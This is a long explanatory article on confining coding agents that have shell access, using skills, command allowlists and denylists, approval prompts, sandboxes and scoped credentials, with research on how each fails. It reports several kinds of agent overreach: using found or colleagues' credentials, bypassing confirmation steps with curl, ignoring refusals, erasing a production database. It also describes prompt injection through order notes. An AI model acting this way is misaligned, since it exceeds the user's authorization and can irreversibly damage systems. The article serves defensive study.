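# Sandboxes, Command Lists and Restricted Credentials for Coding Agents with a General Shell

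## What a coding agent can reach through a shell

A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits code and runs commands in a loop until it judges a task done. Well-known examples are Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex CLI from OpenAI, Gemini CLI from Google and the open-source OpenHands. The software around the model, called the harness, gives it tools, runs its commands and returns the results. One of those tools is usually a general shell, a command interpreter such as Bash, through which the agent can start any installed program with any arguments.

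People who deploy such agents try to limit them with instructions, often written as a skill, which is a folder of text and sometimes scripts that the agent loads for a particular kind of task. They also set boundaries, which are enforced by something other than the model and so hold whatever the model decides. Lists of permitted commands, operating-system sandboxes, network proxies and restricted credentials can all serve as boundaries. The way a command gets from the model to the machine determines what the agent can reach without a boundary, and therefore what a boundary has to stop.

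### One turn of the agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex. The harness sends the model a prompt containing the user's request, the harness's own instructions and a description of the available tools. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call. For the shell tool, that request is short structured text containing the command, the directory to run it in and a time limit. The harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The turn ends when the model returns a final message to the user, which may come after hundreds of calls.

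The model only proposes commands, as Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam (2026) point out in *From model to agent*, so the harness can block each one before it runs. Whether it does depends on its settings. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes a manual mode, in which the harness asks the user before file edits and shell commands, and an auto mode, in which a classifier (a model that sorts actions into acceptable and risky) reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones. Users can also switch the prompts off, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with them off, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

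If the command passes, the shell starts a process. On an ordinary operating system, the process runs as the user who launched the agent, so it can open every file that user can open and connect to every address the machine can reach. It also receives a copy of the environment variables, which are named values that programs read to get their settings and often their passwords. It can use any credential it finds, meaning any password, key or token that a service accepts as proof of permission.

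The harness can inspect a command before it starts, but it can't observe or control what the resulting process does. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* makes this its main argument for controls in the operating system. The process may start others, which inherit the same access, and by the time the harness receives the text output, the effects have already happened. Claude Code saves snapshots that let a user undo the agent's file edits, but Anthropic warns that they don't cover databases, remote services or deployments.

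### Why nobody can list the possible actions in advance

Vendors accept this exposure because a general shell is what makes the agent useful. Every software project has its own build tools, test commands and scripts, and no vendor could supply a separate tool for each. OpenAI's earlier code interpreter ran only Python. The shell tool that Xu and colleagues describe can also run Go or Java programs, start a web server, search text and send requests to other services, all with utilities that have been around for decades. Anthropic's documentation puts the result in one line: ["If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too."]

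There is no useful way to describe the full set of actions an agent can take through a shell. Arguments are free text, and a shell can feed the output of one program into the next, so even a dozen harmless-looking utilities combine into more commands than anyone could review. Interpreters add to the problem because they take programs as input, so a list of what Python can do would have to contain every program. Anthropic therefore treats a rule that lets all Python commands run without asking for permission as practically equivalent to one that allows any command.

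The text of a command also doesn't determine its effect. A command that runs a project's tests executes whatever the test files contain, and the agent may have just edited them. A database query can run on a test system or a live one, depending on an environment variable that isn't in the query.

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) compares an agent with a phone app. An app's developer builds it for a fixed set of tasks and declares its permissions, and a reviewer can analyse the code to see whether it needs them. An agent writes new programs as it works, so the reviewer has no fixed program to analyse. The files, network destinations and credentials that those programs act on are easier to list.

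### The orders example

In an invented example, an online shop runs two copies of its system: production, where customers buy things, and staging, a test copy. Order totals in staging have started to come out wrong, and a developer asks a coding agent to find and fix the cause. The agent loads a skill with two rules. The agent may read production only through report-orders, a small in-house program that prints order data. It may change only staging, and only through deploy-staging, which installs a new version of the code there.

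Besides those two programs, the developer's machine has Python and curl, which sends web requests. It also has psql, the command-line client for PostgreSQL databases, and kubectl, which controls Kubernetes, a system for running services across a cluster of machines. An environment variable contains the production database password, because report-orders needs it, and that password gives both read and write access. The machine also has a cloud token for deploy-staging, which is valid in both environments.

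| Program | Credential | What the agent could do in production |
|---|---|---|
| psql | database password | read or change any table open to that account |
| Python with a database library | database password | the same, from inside a script |
| curl | cloud token | read stored data, alter settings or delete resources through the cloud provider's web interface |
| Python with a web library | cloud token | the same, from inside a script |
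| kubectl | cloud token | restart, replace or delete running services, or run commands inside them |
| deploy-staging | cloud token | install code in production, if a setting within the agent's reach selects the target |
| report-orders | database password | change data, if the agent can edit the program |

The first five routes need no software flaw, because they use Python, curl, psql and kubectl as intended. These programs are mutation-capable, meaning that they can change or delete state. The last two routes depend on how the shop wrote its own tools. Deleting psql from the machine would close only one route, since a few lines of Python can do the same job. But all seven routes depend on two credentials, and the skill removes neither because it is only text. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) observes that with skills in general,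 the model still chooses at run time which tools to call.

### Mistakes, out-of-scope actions and prompt injection

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* distinguishes between the different reasons an agent could take one of these routes, and its distinctions fit the orders example well.

The agent may misjudge what an action will affect. For example, while correcting a few rows in staging, it may mistake the production database for the test copy and change the rows there. A token valid in both environments makes this mistake easy, because no access error stops the agent.

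An out-of-scope action is one that an agent takes during a legitimate task without the user's authorization; some researchers call such actions "overeager". Suppose report-orders prints totals but omits the tax on each item, which the agent needs to compare. The agent finds the password in the environment and uses it to query the production database directly. It has correctly identified the database as production and is trying to complete the task. Anthropic recorded such incidents in its own engineers' sessions. One agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and another attempted migrations (changes to a database's structure) against a production database.

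Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, give a formal definition. Let *A* be the set of actions that the user's prompt authorizes, explicitly or by implication. An operation *op* is overeager when

*op* ∉ *A*, and either *W*(*op*) ≠ ∅ or *R*(*op*) ∩ *S* ≠ ∅,

where *W*(*op*) is what the operation changes, *R*(*op*) is what it reads, and *S* is a list of sensitive places drawn up beforehand. An unauthorized write always counts. An unauthorized read counts only if it touches something on the list, so the agent's direct query for tax figures would escape this definition unless somebody had listed the production database. The skill forbids the query either way.

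Qu and colleagues ran about 7,500 trials on 500 harmless-looking tasks that contained traps, such as a request to tidy a folder holding the only backup of production credentials. Agents overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs under the Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI harnesses, and in 0.2% to 4.5% under OpenHands, which asks before it continues. The researchers kept only tasks in which a careless agent would trip more traps than a cautious one, so these rates are a poor guide to how often agents overstep in ordinary work. The comparison between harnesses is more informative. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the harness.

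*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) tests more realistically whether agents use credentials they find. A second model continued each of 100 real coding sessions, playing the user and supplying the results of commands. The agent had to submit a code change, but the service rejected its own credential, and a colleague's valid one was in a nearby file. Three recent models used the colleague's credential in between 1 and 6 of the 100 sessions. In *SNARE* (2026), all four combinations of agent and model leaked production credentials during a routine data migration. That result comes from a single task, and the gap between the two studies suggests that the rate depends heavily on the situation. Even at 3% per occasion, an organization with fifty independent occasions would have a 78% chance of at least one such use.

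Prompt injection lets an outsider direct the agent by placing text in material it reads, which the model then follows as if it were an instruction from its user. In the orders example, a customer could write such text into an order's delivery note, report-orders would print it, and the agent would read it as part of its permitted work. The best current models resist this far better than earlier ones. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, testers tried 72 scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 19.03% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with full access and 5.83% with its automatic review switched on. However, the testers had tuned the attacks to an older Claude model, and an attacker who can practise on the current one is more likely to succeed than a fixed set of attacks would indicate.

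Anthropic adds a fourth possibility, a misaligned model pursuing its own goal, though the company had not seen this in practice when it wrote the list. Boundaries need to handle this case much like prompt injection, because both involve a deliberate attempt to get around them. A reminder or a clearer name for the production server may prevent a mistake but does little to stop such an attempt.

### Older principles that apply

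Computer security researchers made that distinction long before language models existed. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, wrote that "mistake-preventing mechanisms that can be deliberately bypassed have little value in providing protection". Three of their eight design principles apply directly to the orders example.

Least privilege requires every program and every user to operate "using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Its main purpose is to limit the damage from an accident or error. The agent needs to read some orders in production and change staging, but on this machine it has write access to the whole production database and a token for the production cluster.

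Default denial, which Saltzer and Schroeder call fail-safe defaults, means that access decisions rest "on permission rather than exclusion". They favor it because legitimate users soon complain about a missing permission, whereas a missing prohibition may go unnoticed in normal use. For example, normal use may not reveal that a rule forbidding psql has overlooked Python.

"The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" defines complete mediation as the requirement that "every access to every object must be checked for authority". A harness that inspects commands checks the launch of a Python script but does not check the database connection that the script then opens. The paper also urges skepticism toward schemes that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check, since the authority may have changed.

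These principles are hard to apply to agents. Christodorescu and colleagues note that the least privilege for a task is unknown until the user states the task, and that it changes with the next request. They also argue that agents lack the layers at which older systems enforced policy. This seems too strong for a coding agent with a shell, because every process it starts still needs the operating system to open files and connections. However, while the operating system can detect a connection to the database server, it can't distinguish a query that reads one order from one that deletes them all.

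The agent in the orders example has ambient authority, which is permission that a process has because of where it runs or what it can read, without anyone having granted it for the task. In *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture*, Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues (2026) find that this is normal for coding agents, which inherit access to files, credentials and the network when they are installed and then read untrusted text from repositories and issue trackers.

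*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gives the classic example of the consequences. A compiler at a commercial computing service had permission to write in its own system directory, where it stored usage statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory. When a user gave that file's name as the destination for debugging output, the compiler overwrote the billing records. It ran "with authority stemming from two sources", the user and the system, and had no way to specify which one to use for a given file.

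A coding agent that obeys a delivery note is in the same position. The instruction comes from a customer and the token from the developer, but the production cluster checks only that the token is valid. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that names one object and carries the permission to use it. A program then cannot use authority it received for one purpose on something else. A deploy-staging token valid only in staging would be a rough modern equivalent.

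## Why written instructions do not confine the agent

An agent that always followed both rules of the orders skill would never use psql, curl or kubectl on production. Rules like these help, and in some tests a clear statement of scope cut out-of-scope actions by three quarters or more. But the rules are only text given to the model, so an agent that doesn't follow them can still use those tools on production.

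### How a skill reaches the model

Anthropic introduced skills in October 2025 and released the format as an open standard two months later. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that several dozen products have since adopted it, including Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Gemini CLI and Codex. Agent Skills' *Specification* requires only one file, SKILL.md, which opens with a header giving the skill's name and a description of up to 1,024 characters. The rest of the file is free text. The skill's folder can also hold scripts, reference documents and templates.

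An agent loads a skill in three stages. At startup it receives only the name and description of each installed skill, about 100 tokens each (tokens are the word fragments that models process). When a request seems to match a description, the agent loads all of SKILL.md. It opens the skill's other files only if the task requires them. If it runs one of the skill's scripts, only the output enters the conversation, not the source code.

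The model decides whether a request matches a skill by comparing it with the skill's description. Suppose the description in the orders example mentions order totals in staging, and a developer asks why a customer's invoice looks wrong. The agent may not load the skill, and would then do the whole task without reading either rule. Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills*, part of the Claude Code documentation, advises skill authors to measure separately whether the model invokes a skill when it should and whether it then does what the author intended.

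The agent can also lose a skill after loading it. In a long session, the harness summarizes older messages to free space. Claude Code then restores the skills the agent has used, starting with the most recently used, but keeps only the first 5,000 tokens of each and at most 25,000 tokens in total. A rule near the end of a long skill can therefore disappear partway through a task, and so can an entire skill that the agent loaded early.

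While written instructions are in the conversation, the model reads them alongside the user's request, file contents and command output. Anthropic describes CLAUDE.md, a file of standing project instructions that Claude Code loads at the start of every conversation, as "context, not enforced configuration". For actions that must never happen, the company directs users to a hook, a program that the harness runs before a tool call and that can block the call. A skill's text enters the same conversation, so this description also applies to it.

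In Claude Code, a deployment skill's author can mark it so that only the user may start it. If the model tries to start it anyway, Claude Code blocks the call and instructs the model not to carry out the same steps another way. The block stops the model from starting the skill, but only the instruction protects the deployment, because the commands listed in the skill are ordinary shell commands that the model could run directly.

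Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building other agents on the same harness, has a similar gap. A developer can restrict which skills the model may invoke, but Anthropic notes in its documentation that the model can still reach the excluded skills' files through the shell. An earlier version of that documentation, *Agent Skills in the SDK*, called the option "a context filter, not a sandbox".

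### The allowed-tools field

The header of a skill may include a field named allowed-tools, which Agent Skills defines as a list of "pre-approved" tools. The specification does not require a harness to refuse tools missing from the list. An agent may therefore be able to run other commands even if the skill's author lists only report-orders and deploy-staging, though the author could reasonably expect otherwise. Agent Skills also labels the field experimental and warns that support varies between products. Willison (2025), a software developer who reviewed the specification when it came out, called it "quite heavily under-specified" and gave this field as one of his examples.

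In Claude Code, the field lets the agent use the listed tools without asking for approval during the turn that invokes the skill, and the grant ends with the user's next message. Anthropic states that every other tool remains callable under the user's normal permission settings. Listing the two approved programs in the orders skill would therefore save the developer a few prompts but leave psql, curl, Python and kubectl as reachable as before.

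The field can even widen access. A skill stored in a code repository can list broad tools for itself, and Claude Code applies that list in a non-interactive run even if the user has never marked the folder as trusted. Anthropic advises people to review the field before running Claude Code in such a repository. Organizations can also set a policy that makes Claude Code ignore the field.

Authors can't rely on the field's meaning staying the same either. According to Anthropic's earlier SDK documentation, allowed-tools had no effect in the SDK, but according to the current version, it pre-approves tools, as in Claude Code.

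*Towards Secure Agent Skills* uses sets to describe the underlying problem. Let *M* be everything the agent can do on the machine, and let *D* ⊆ *M* be the actions that a skill declares in its description and header. The specification doesn't require *D* to be complete, and it doesn't require a harness to keep the agent within *D*, so the undeclared actions, *M* \ *D*, remain available. For the orders skill, *D* contains two programs and *M* \ *D* contains most of the routes to production. The paper is mainly about malicious skills, whose authors exploit this gap on purpose, but the gap is just as large when the author is honest.

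Claude Code has another field, disallowed-tools, that does restrict the agent. While the skill is active, the harness makes the listed tools unavailable to the model. The restriction ends with the user's next message, and other products need not support the field because it is not part of the shared format. Disallowing the shell would block every route in the orders example, but it would also prevent the agent from running the tests, the build and both approved programs.

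### Making a route unlikely and removing it

A skill only makes an action more or less likely, while a boundary can make it impossible. If the shop replaces the production password with a read-only one, the agent can no longer use psql to change an order in production, whether it mistook production for staging, was too eager to finish or followed an instruction in a delivery note. The skill has to influence the model in each of these cases, and its effect depends on the model, the request, the length of the session and whatever else the agent has read.

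A low probability per task may still be too high. Let *q* be the probability that the agent takes some forbidden route during one task. If tasks are independent and *q* is constant, the probability of at least one such action in *n* tasks is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

With *q* = 0.1% and *n* = 1,000, this comes to 63%. The figures below are illustrative, and no study has measured these values of *q* for a real workload.

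| Probability per task | 100 tasks | 1,000 tasks | 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

A better skill helps by moving an organization down a row. A team that runs a hundred tasks a year might accept the risk in the second row. An organization running thousands a month would probably soon see an incident even in the third row, and one incident may be enough to cause serious damage. In 2026, a Cursor agent erased the production database of the company PocketOS along with its backup.

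Failures in real tasks tend to cluster around particular situations, such as the missing tax figures in report-orders, so the tasks are not independent. For the same average failure rate, clustering lowers the chance of at least one failure but raises the chance of several together. Prompt injection fits the formula even less well, since an attacker looks for an input on which the instructions fail and then uses it.

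Boundaries can fail too, because administrators misconfigure them and sandboxes have bugs. Even a perfect boundary covers only some routes. A read-only password, for example, would not stop the agent from using the cloud token to install code in production. But a boundary is easier to check than an instruction. The shop can log in with the new password, attempt a harmless write to a test table in production, and learn at once whether the database refuses. The password's permissions stay the same when the model changes. With instructions alone, keeping the chance of an incident below 5% over 1,000 tasks would require *q* to be no more than about 0.005%. Demonstrating a rate that low with 95% confidence would take roughly 60,000 representative test runs without a single violation, and the shop would have to repeat them whenever the model changed or someone edited a skill.

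### Skills that broke their own rules

In *No Attack Required*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents follow the safety rules in published skills when nobody is trying to make them misbehave. In March 2026, they collected all 13,433 skills on the marketplace of OpenClaw, an open-source agent harness. They selected 402 that stated explicit safety rules, could change something, handled sensitive material such as passwords or personal data, and came with working code.

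Their tool, SEFZ, is a fuzzer, a program that tests software by generating large numbers of inputs. It first converts each rule into a forbidden path with a source, a sink and a gate. For the rule "deletions require user confirmation", the source is the user's request, the sink is the deletion and the gate is the confirmation. A run breaks the rule if its record contains a chain of steps from source to sink that does not pass through a gate.

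SEFZ then has a language model write requests that an ordinary user might make, and runs each one three times in a container that simulates any operation with side effects. It scores how close the agent came to the forbidden path and rewrites the request accordingly, for up to 50 rounds. The rewrites add urgency, add a claim that a spouse has already agreed, or replace "delete" with "take care of". A filter removes jailbreaks and attempts to override the agent's instructions. The agent and the fuzzer both ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

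SEFZ found at least one violation in 120 of the 402 skills, or 29.9%. The share was highest for communication skills (34.7%) and for security and authentication skills (34.3%).

This percentage is the share of skills in which a persistent search found at least one request that led to a violation, not a failure rate per task. It depends on how good the search is. On a sample of 50 skills, the full method found violations in 17, while a version restricted to stock paraphrases found them in 8. SEFZ also merges the records of the three runs before checking them, so a forbidden chain could in principle combine steps from different runs. "Harmless" here includes requests with false claims of authority, which some readers would call manipulation. Still, the study establishes that rules written by skill authors often fail without any hidden instructions or malicious code.

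A skill for Coda, an online document service, had rules covering deletion, publishing and permission changes. To publish a document, the agent had to run the skill's own command-line program with an option confirming that publication was intended. A separate language model rated the rules clear and well written.

The user asked the agent to publish a document. The agent tried exactly the command that the skill prescribed, including the confirmation option, and the command failed because the program had no publish function. The agent then sent a request directly to Coda's web interface with curl. In the simulation this published the document, and no confirmation step occurred anywhere along the way. (Elsewhere the paper gives a different account of the defect, in which the program ignores the confirmation option. Under either account the safeguard existed only in the instructions.)

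The agent followed the skill until the documented method stopped working. It could then switch to a direct request because curl was installed and the service accepted the request. If a boundary had blocked that request, the agent would have had two failed attempts and a reason to ask the user. The orders example has the same weakness. If deploy-staging failed with an obscure error, an agent trying to finish the task could use curl with the cloud token, which is valid in production.

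Other skills in the study failed similarly. One security skill required the agent to run a script that the skill's author had forgotten to include, so the agent wrote and ran its own. Another skill prohibited a risky installation option and listed safer alternatives, all of which failed in the test environment, so the agent used the prohibited option. Li, Wen and colleagues conclude that when a required resource is missing, agents put completing the task ahead of following the rule.

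A smart-home skill had two ways to operate a door lock. One checked a list of protected devices and asked for confirmation, while the other was a general command that did neither. When asked to unlock the front door, the agent used the general command, which bypassed the part of the safeguard that was in code. The protected way would not have helped much, since its confirmation prompt waited for keyboard input, which an agent doesn't have, and treated the lack of an answer as consent.

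The researchers attribute most violations to six recurring defects, including undefined terms, contradictory rules and warnings placed after the steps they apply to. They recommend writing rules that a program could test. Such a rule would have helped in an email skill that required confirmation without defining it. The user refused, but the agent sent the message anyway, reasoning that the user had already approved it by supplying the subject and text. Better wording has limits, though. In 46 of the 120 skills with violations, the separate model had rated every rule as well written. It judged only the text, without seeing whether the commands worked or what else the agent could run. A human reviewer who read only the skill would lack the same information.

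### How much a clear statement of scope helps

The best evidence in favor of written instructions comes from Qu and colleagues, whose 500 trap-filled tasks and roughly 7,500 runs the previous section introduced. The tasks cover 24 kinds of overreach, such as excessive cleanup and hoarding credentials. Before admitting a task, the researchers ran three scripted agents on it: a cautious one, a moderate one and an overeager one. If *T* denotes the set of traps that each triggers, a task qualified only when

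*T*(cautious) ⊆ *T*(moderate) ⊆ *T*(overeager),

with the first and last sets different. It also had to be possible to finish the task without triggering anything, so overstepping was never necessary.

The researchers intercepted each run's shell commands and also collected the harness's event log, because coding agents have built-in tools for reading and editing files that bypass the shell. They compared snapshots of the files from before and after each run to see what had changed, then applied fixed rules to determine whether the agent had triggered a trap. A person relabelled 50 runs and found that the rules had flagged every real case among them, but about a quarter of the flagged runs were false alarms, all from a single kind of task. The published rates are therefore somewhat too high.

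To measure the effect of instructions, the researchers prepared a separate set of 76 tasks, each in two versions. The prompts for the two versions were byte-for-byte identical except that one included a block of text stating what the user had authorized. Claude Code ran both versions with three models.

| Model in Claude Code | Overstepped, scope stated | Overstepped, scope omitted |
|---|---|---|
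| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

Stating the scope reduced overstepping by about three quarters for Sonnet 4.6 and about four fifths for MiniMax-M2.7, and eliminated it for GLM-4.6. Qu and colleagues treat the effect as a flaw in benchmark design, since an agent that has read the limits no longer needs to infer them. For anyone deploying an agent, the effect is a good reason to write the limits down, and few other measures take so little effort.

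It is less certain how far the result applies to skills, because the block of text was in the user's own prompt, next to the task, whereas a skill's rules may load late, drop out or never load. The size of the effect was also inconsistent. In the main benchmark, which also varied the prompt style, files and distractions, stating the scope lowered GLM-4.6's rate by only 2.6 percentage points. The MiniMax-M2.7 runs without the scope statement gave a rate of 21.1%, but a repeat with a different random seed gave 6.6%.

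The best result in the table, no violations in 76 runs, is still consistent with a violation rate as high as 4.8% (the upper end of the 95% confidence interval). The other two models violated the limits in about 4% of runs even though they had been given them. The tasks were chosen to tempt the agent, so the rate in ordinary work is presumably lower, but it would have to be about 800 times lower to match the 0.005% in the earlier calculation.

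### What the harness contributes

In the same study, the choice of harness had a larger effect than the choice of model. OpenHands, which asks before it continues, had the lowest rates. It completed 74.8% of its tasks, compared with 69.9% for Claude Code, so its low rates were not the result of doing less. However, the OpenHands figures exclude runs that timed out, which may make its results look better than they are.

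*SNARE*, a follow-up by an overlapping group of researchers, suggests that a harness that asks is not safer. It tested the same four harnesses with five models each, at 500 runs per combination, and found overstepping in 19.51% of the 10,000 runs. OpenHands had the highest average, at 36.16%, and reached 57.20% with GLM-5. The lowest rate for any combination was 4.80%, for Gemini CLI with GPT-5.3-Codex.

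The two studies differ in ways that could explain part of the reversal. *SNARE* directed more of its runs to the kinds of task that had already produced violations, and it added mild pressure to the prompts or files. It also counted any unrequested file addition or deletion as a violation, which would penalize a harness that leaves working files behind. *SNARE* describes 19.51% as an elicitation rate, meaning how often its method could provoke overstepping, and warns against reading it as the frequency in normal use.

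Both studies nevertheless found that the harness mattered more than the model. In *SNARE*, the harness accounted for 56% of the explained variation between combinations, compared with 21% for the model and 23% for the interaction of the two. GLM-5 overstepped in 8.00% of runs in Claude Code and 57.20% in OpenHands. An instruction that works in one harness may therefore be much less effective in another, even with the same model. A skill's author usually controls neither the harness nor the model, because the skill format is meant to work across products.

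These results also don't settle how much asking the user for approval helps. A harness that waits for an answer enforces a boundary at that moment, but the protection depends on that answer, and people who see many such requests tend to approve them without reading them.

### Newer models

The models in these studies, including Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex and GLM-5, date from early 2026 or before, so their rates should not be taken as those of current models. The test by Lim and Neo described earlier is a better guide, although its situation was also artificial. In that test, three more recent models used a colleague's credential in at most 6 of 100 sessions.

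If a future model overstepped a hundred times less often than these, organizations would likely give it more and longer tasks with less supervision, so *n* would grow as *q* fell. The number of incidents would depend on which changed faster. A very reliable model might still make some boundaries unnecessary for low-stakes work, where their inconvenience exceeds the expected damage. Removing them is much harder to justify for a production database, since a single error could be irreversible and a password with narrower permissions adds little inconvenience.

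Instructions are still necessary for anything a boundary can't enforce. Database permissions can block writes to production, but they can't determine whether a proposed correction to a staging row is right. The skill can explain how order totals should add up and which tests to run before deploying. It can also tell the agent what to do when a command is refused. If the Coda skill had told the agent to stop and report when the publish command failed, the agent might well have done so. The shop could add the same instruction about deploy-staging to its own skill in a minute, but an agent that ignored it could still use the cloud token in production.

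## Command allowlists, denylists and approval prompts

The harness can block a request to production, whereas a skill can only tell the agent not to make one. Most coding agents block commands by comparing them with lists of rules and referring any unlisted command to a person or a classifier. This check is a boundary, but it covers only what the harness can work out from the command's text.

### The three-list gate

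*One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026) describes a gate that Claude Code, Codex and the open-source agent OpenCode all use in some form. A denylist holds commands the agent must never run, and an allowlist holds commands it may run without asking. All other commands form an implicit ask-list and go to an evaluator, which is usually the user but increasingly a model. The harness checks the denylist first, so it refuses a command that appears on both lists.

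Claude Code also accepts explicit ask rules. It checks deny rules, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match, even if a later rule is more specific. A rule that denies every command of a cloud provider's client therefore blocks even a harmless command that an allow rule names. Codex applies the strictest matching rule, according to OpenAI's *Rules*. But its rules decide only which commands may run outside its sandbox, so an unlisted command can still run inside the sandbox without approval.

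Suppose the shop in the orders example denies psql and allows report-orders, deploy-staging and the project's test command.

| Proposed command | What the gate does | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| psql with a query | refuses it | whether another program will use the same password |
| report-orders | runs it | whether the agent has edited the program |
| the project's tests | runs them | what the test files now contain |
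| deploy-staging | runs it | whether a setting points it at production |
| a new Python script | asks | what the script does |
| curl to the cloud provider | asks | whether the request affects production |

For the last two commands, the gate is only as good as the evaluator. For the three it allows, nobody looks at all.

### How a rule matches a command

Codex treats a command as a list of arguments, and a rule specifies how that list must begin. A rule for `gh pr view`, which displays a proposed code change on GitHub, matches any command that starts with those three words, but not one with an option between "pr" and "view". When an allow rule fails to match for this reason, the user gets an unnecessary prompt, and when a forbid rule fails to match, the command goes on to whatever rule or evaluator comes next. Rule authors can attach examples of commands that should and shouldn't match,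 which Codex tests when it loads the rules, but these tests catch only the variations that the author thought of.

Claude Code compares a rule with the whole text of the command, and an asterisk stands for any text, including spaces. The rule `git log *` allows one git subcommand, while `git *` allows all of them. The rule `ls *` covers the program that lists files, while `ls*`, without the space, also covers lsof, an unrelated program. An asterisk before the subcommand allows any option that can go there, including one that makes git start another program. Claude Code shows users a warning about such allow rules at startup.

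Shells accept several commands on one line, so a rule that allowed the first could let the rest through. Claude Code splits the line and requires permission for every part. One denied part blocks the whole line, even inside a loop. Codex splits only simple chains of plain words. If the line contains a redirection, a variable, a wildcard or a loop, Codex treats it as a single call to the shell with the entire script as an argument. A rule about git then doesn't match, because the command now begins with the name of the shell. OpenAI describes this as conservative, which is true for allow rules. But a rule that forbids a program also fails to match, so whether the program is blocked depends on the sandbox and on how Codex handles unlisted commands.

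A command can also begin by setting an environment variable, such as one that selects the database for a query. In Claude Code, an allow rule matches such a command only if the variable is one of a few that Anthropic considers safe, while a deny rule matches it whatever the variable is. If Claude Code can't parse a command, it doesn't treat it as read-only and asks for approval. In manual mode, it does the same for any command longer than 10,000 characters. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of default denial calls for this kind of asymmetry.

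Scripts are harder to control because the harness checks only the command that launches them. In Claude Code, a rule against reading a password file applies to the agent's own file tools and to shell commands it recognizes, such as cat, but not to a Python script that opens the file itself. Anthropic states that a deny or ask rule for a shell command "isn't a security boundary around the program". It directs users to the operating-system sandbox for firm limits on file and network access, and to hooks for checking commands with their own logic.

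### Text and effect

Better parsing would not solve the whole problem. Let *c* be the text of a command, *s* the state of the machine and of the services it can reach, and *E*(*c*, *s*) the change that results from running *c* in that state. Let *H* be the set of harmful changes. A rule *r* computes its answer from *c* alone. To be exact, it would have to satisfy

*r*(*c*) = block if and only if *E*(*c*, *s*) ∈ *H*, for every state *s*.

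Judging commands by their text fails with a general shell. Many different commands have the same effect, so a rule that blocks one leaves the others available. A command's effect can also depend on the state of the system when it runs, so a rule that always allows or always blocks it will sometimes be wrong.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates why a project's state matters with a request to remove old build files and recompile a project. The agent proposes the same make command in two projects. In one, the build file defines "clean" as deleting the build folder. In the other, "clean" also deletes the source code and the repository's history. An approver who sees only the request and the command cannot tell the two cases apart.

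Chen and Lin formalize the case of many texts with one effect. They define an operation *o* as a change of state, such as the disappearance of a particular file. A denylist *L* blocks *o* if it matches at least one command that performs *o*. It blocks *o* fully only if

for every command *c* that performs *o*, *L* matches *c*.

If a list matches some of these commands and misses others, the authors call it incomplete for that operation.

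### How incomplete denylists are

To measure this, Chen and Lin collected 1,709 denylists containing 13,332 rules from GitHub. A thousand were for Claude Code, sampled from more than 24,000 repositories, and the rest were for OpenCode and Codex. They examined seven file operations: reading, writing, creating, deleting, copying, changing permissions and changing ownership. They left out network transfers because those would have required simulated servers.

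Their tool, ShellSieve, gives a language model a program's documentation and prompts it for arguments that would let the program perform one of these operations on its own. ShellSieve then runs the proposed command in a sandbox on newly created files. To test reading, for example, it puts a random marker in a file and checks whether the marker appears in the output. If the attempt fails, the model receives the error message and can correct the command up to five times. ShellSieve tests the commands on the denylists to establish which operations each list blocks, and it tests the programs in a standard Debian Linux installation to find the ones each list misses.

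Among the lists that blocked a given operation, between 69.0% and 98.6% were incomplete, depending on the operation. Lists from the most popular projects were incomplete less often for four of the seven operations, but only 11 lists came from projects with a thousand or more stars. The rate of incomplete lists was above 44% in every group of projects.

Completing a list takes a lot of additions. The counts below are for the programs on the Debian machine.

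| Operation | Average number of commands to add | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Read a file | 217 | 200–222 |
| Create a file | 98 | 63–180 |
| Write to a file | 97 | 5–106 |
| Delete a file | 54 | 38–58 |
| Copy a file | 39 | 27–40 |
| Change ownership | 11 | 7–12 |
| Change permissions | 3 | 1–13 |

Fully blocking every operation that a denylist already partly blocked required adding 180 programs on average and 603 at most. The average is lower than for reading alone because many lists don't cover reading. Many of these programs also have everyday uses, so a complete list would interfere with normal development. Installing new software could also make the list incomplete again.

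Chen and Lin tested three explanations for the omissions and accepted two. First, list writers appear not to know the less common programs. Rarely installed programs were more likely to be missing, except in the case of deletion, where popularity made almost no difference. Second, list writers appear to leave out versatile programs on purpose, to keep them available for harmless work. Programs that could perform several of the operations were missing from a median of 664 lists, compared with 281 for programs that could perform only one. The evidence for this second explanation is weaker than the paper suggests, because a program that performs several operations has more chances to count as an omission. The medians could therefore differ even if nobody had left a program out deliberately.

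They rejected the explanation that programs were missed because their abilities are obscure. Programs whose short help page mentions the operation were far more likely to be omitted (40.1%) than programs whose page doesn't (5.7%). A patient reader could have found most of the gaps by reading the documentation.

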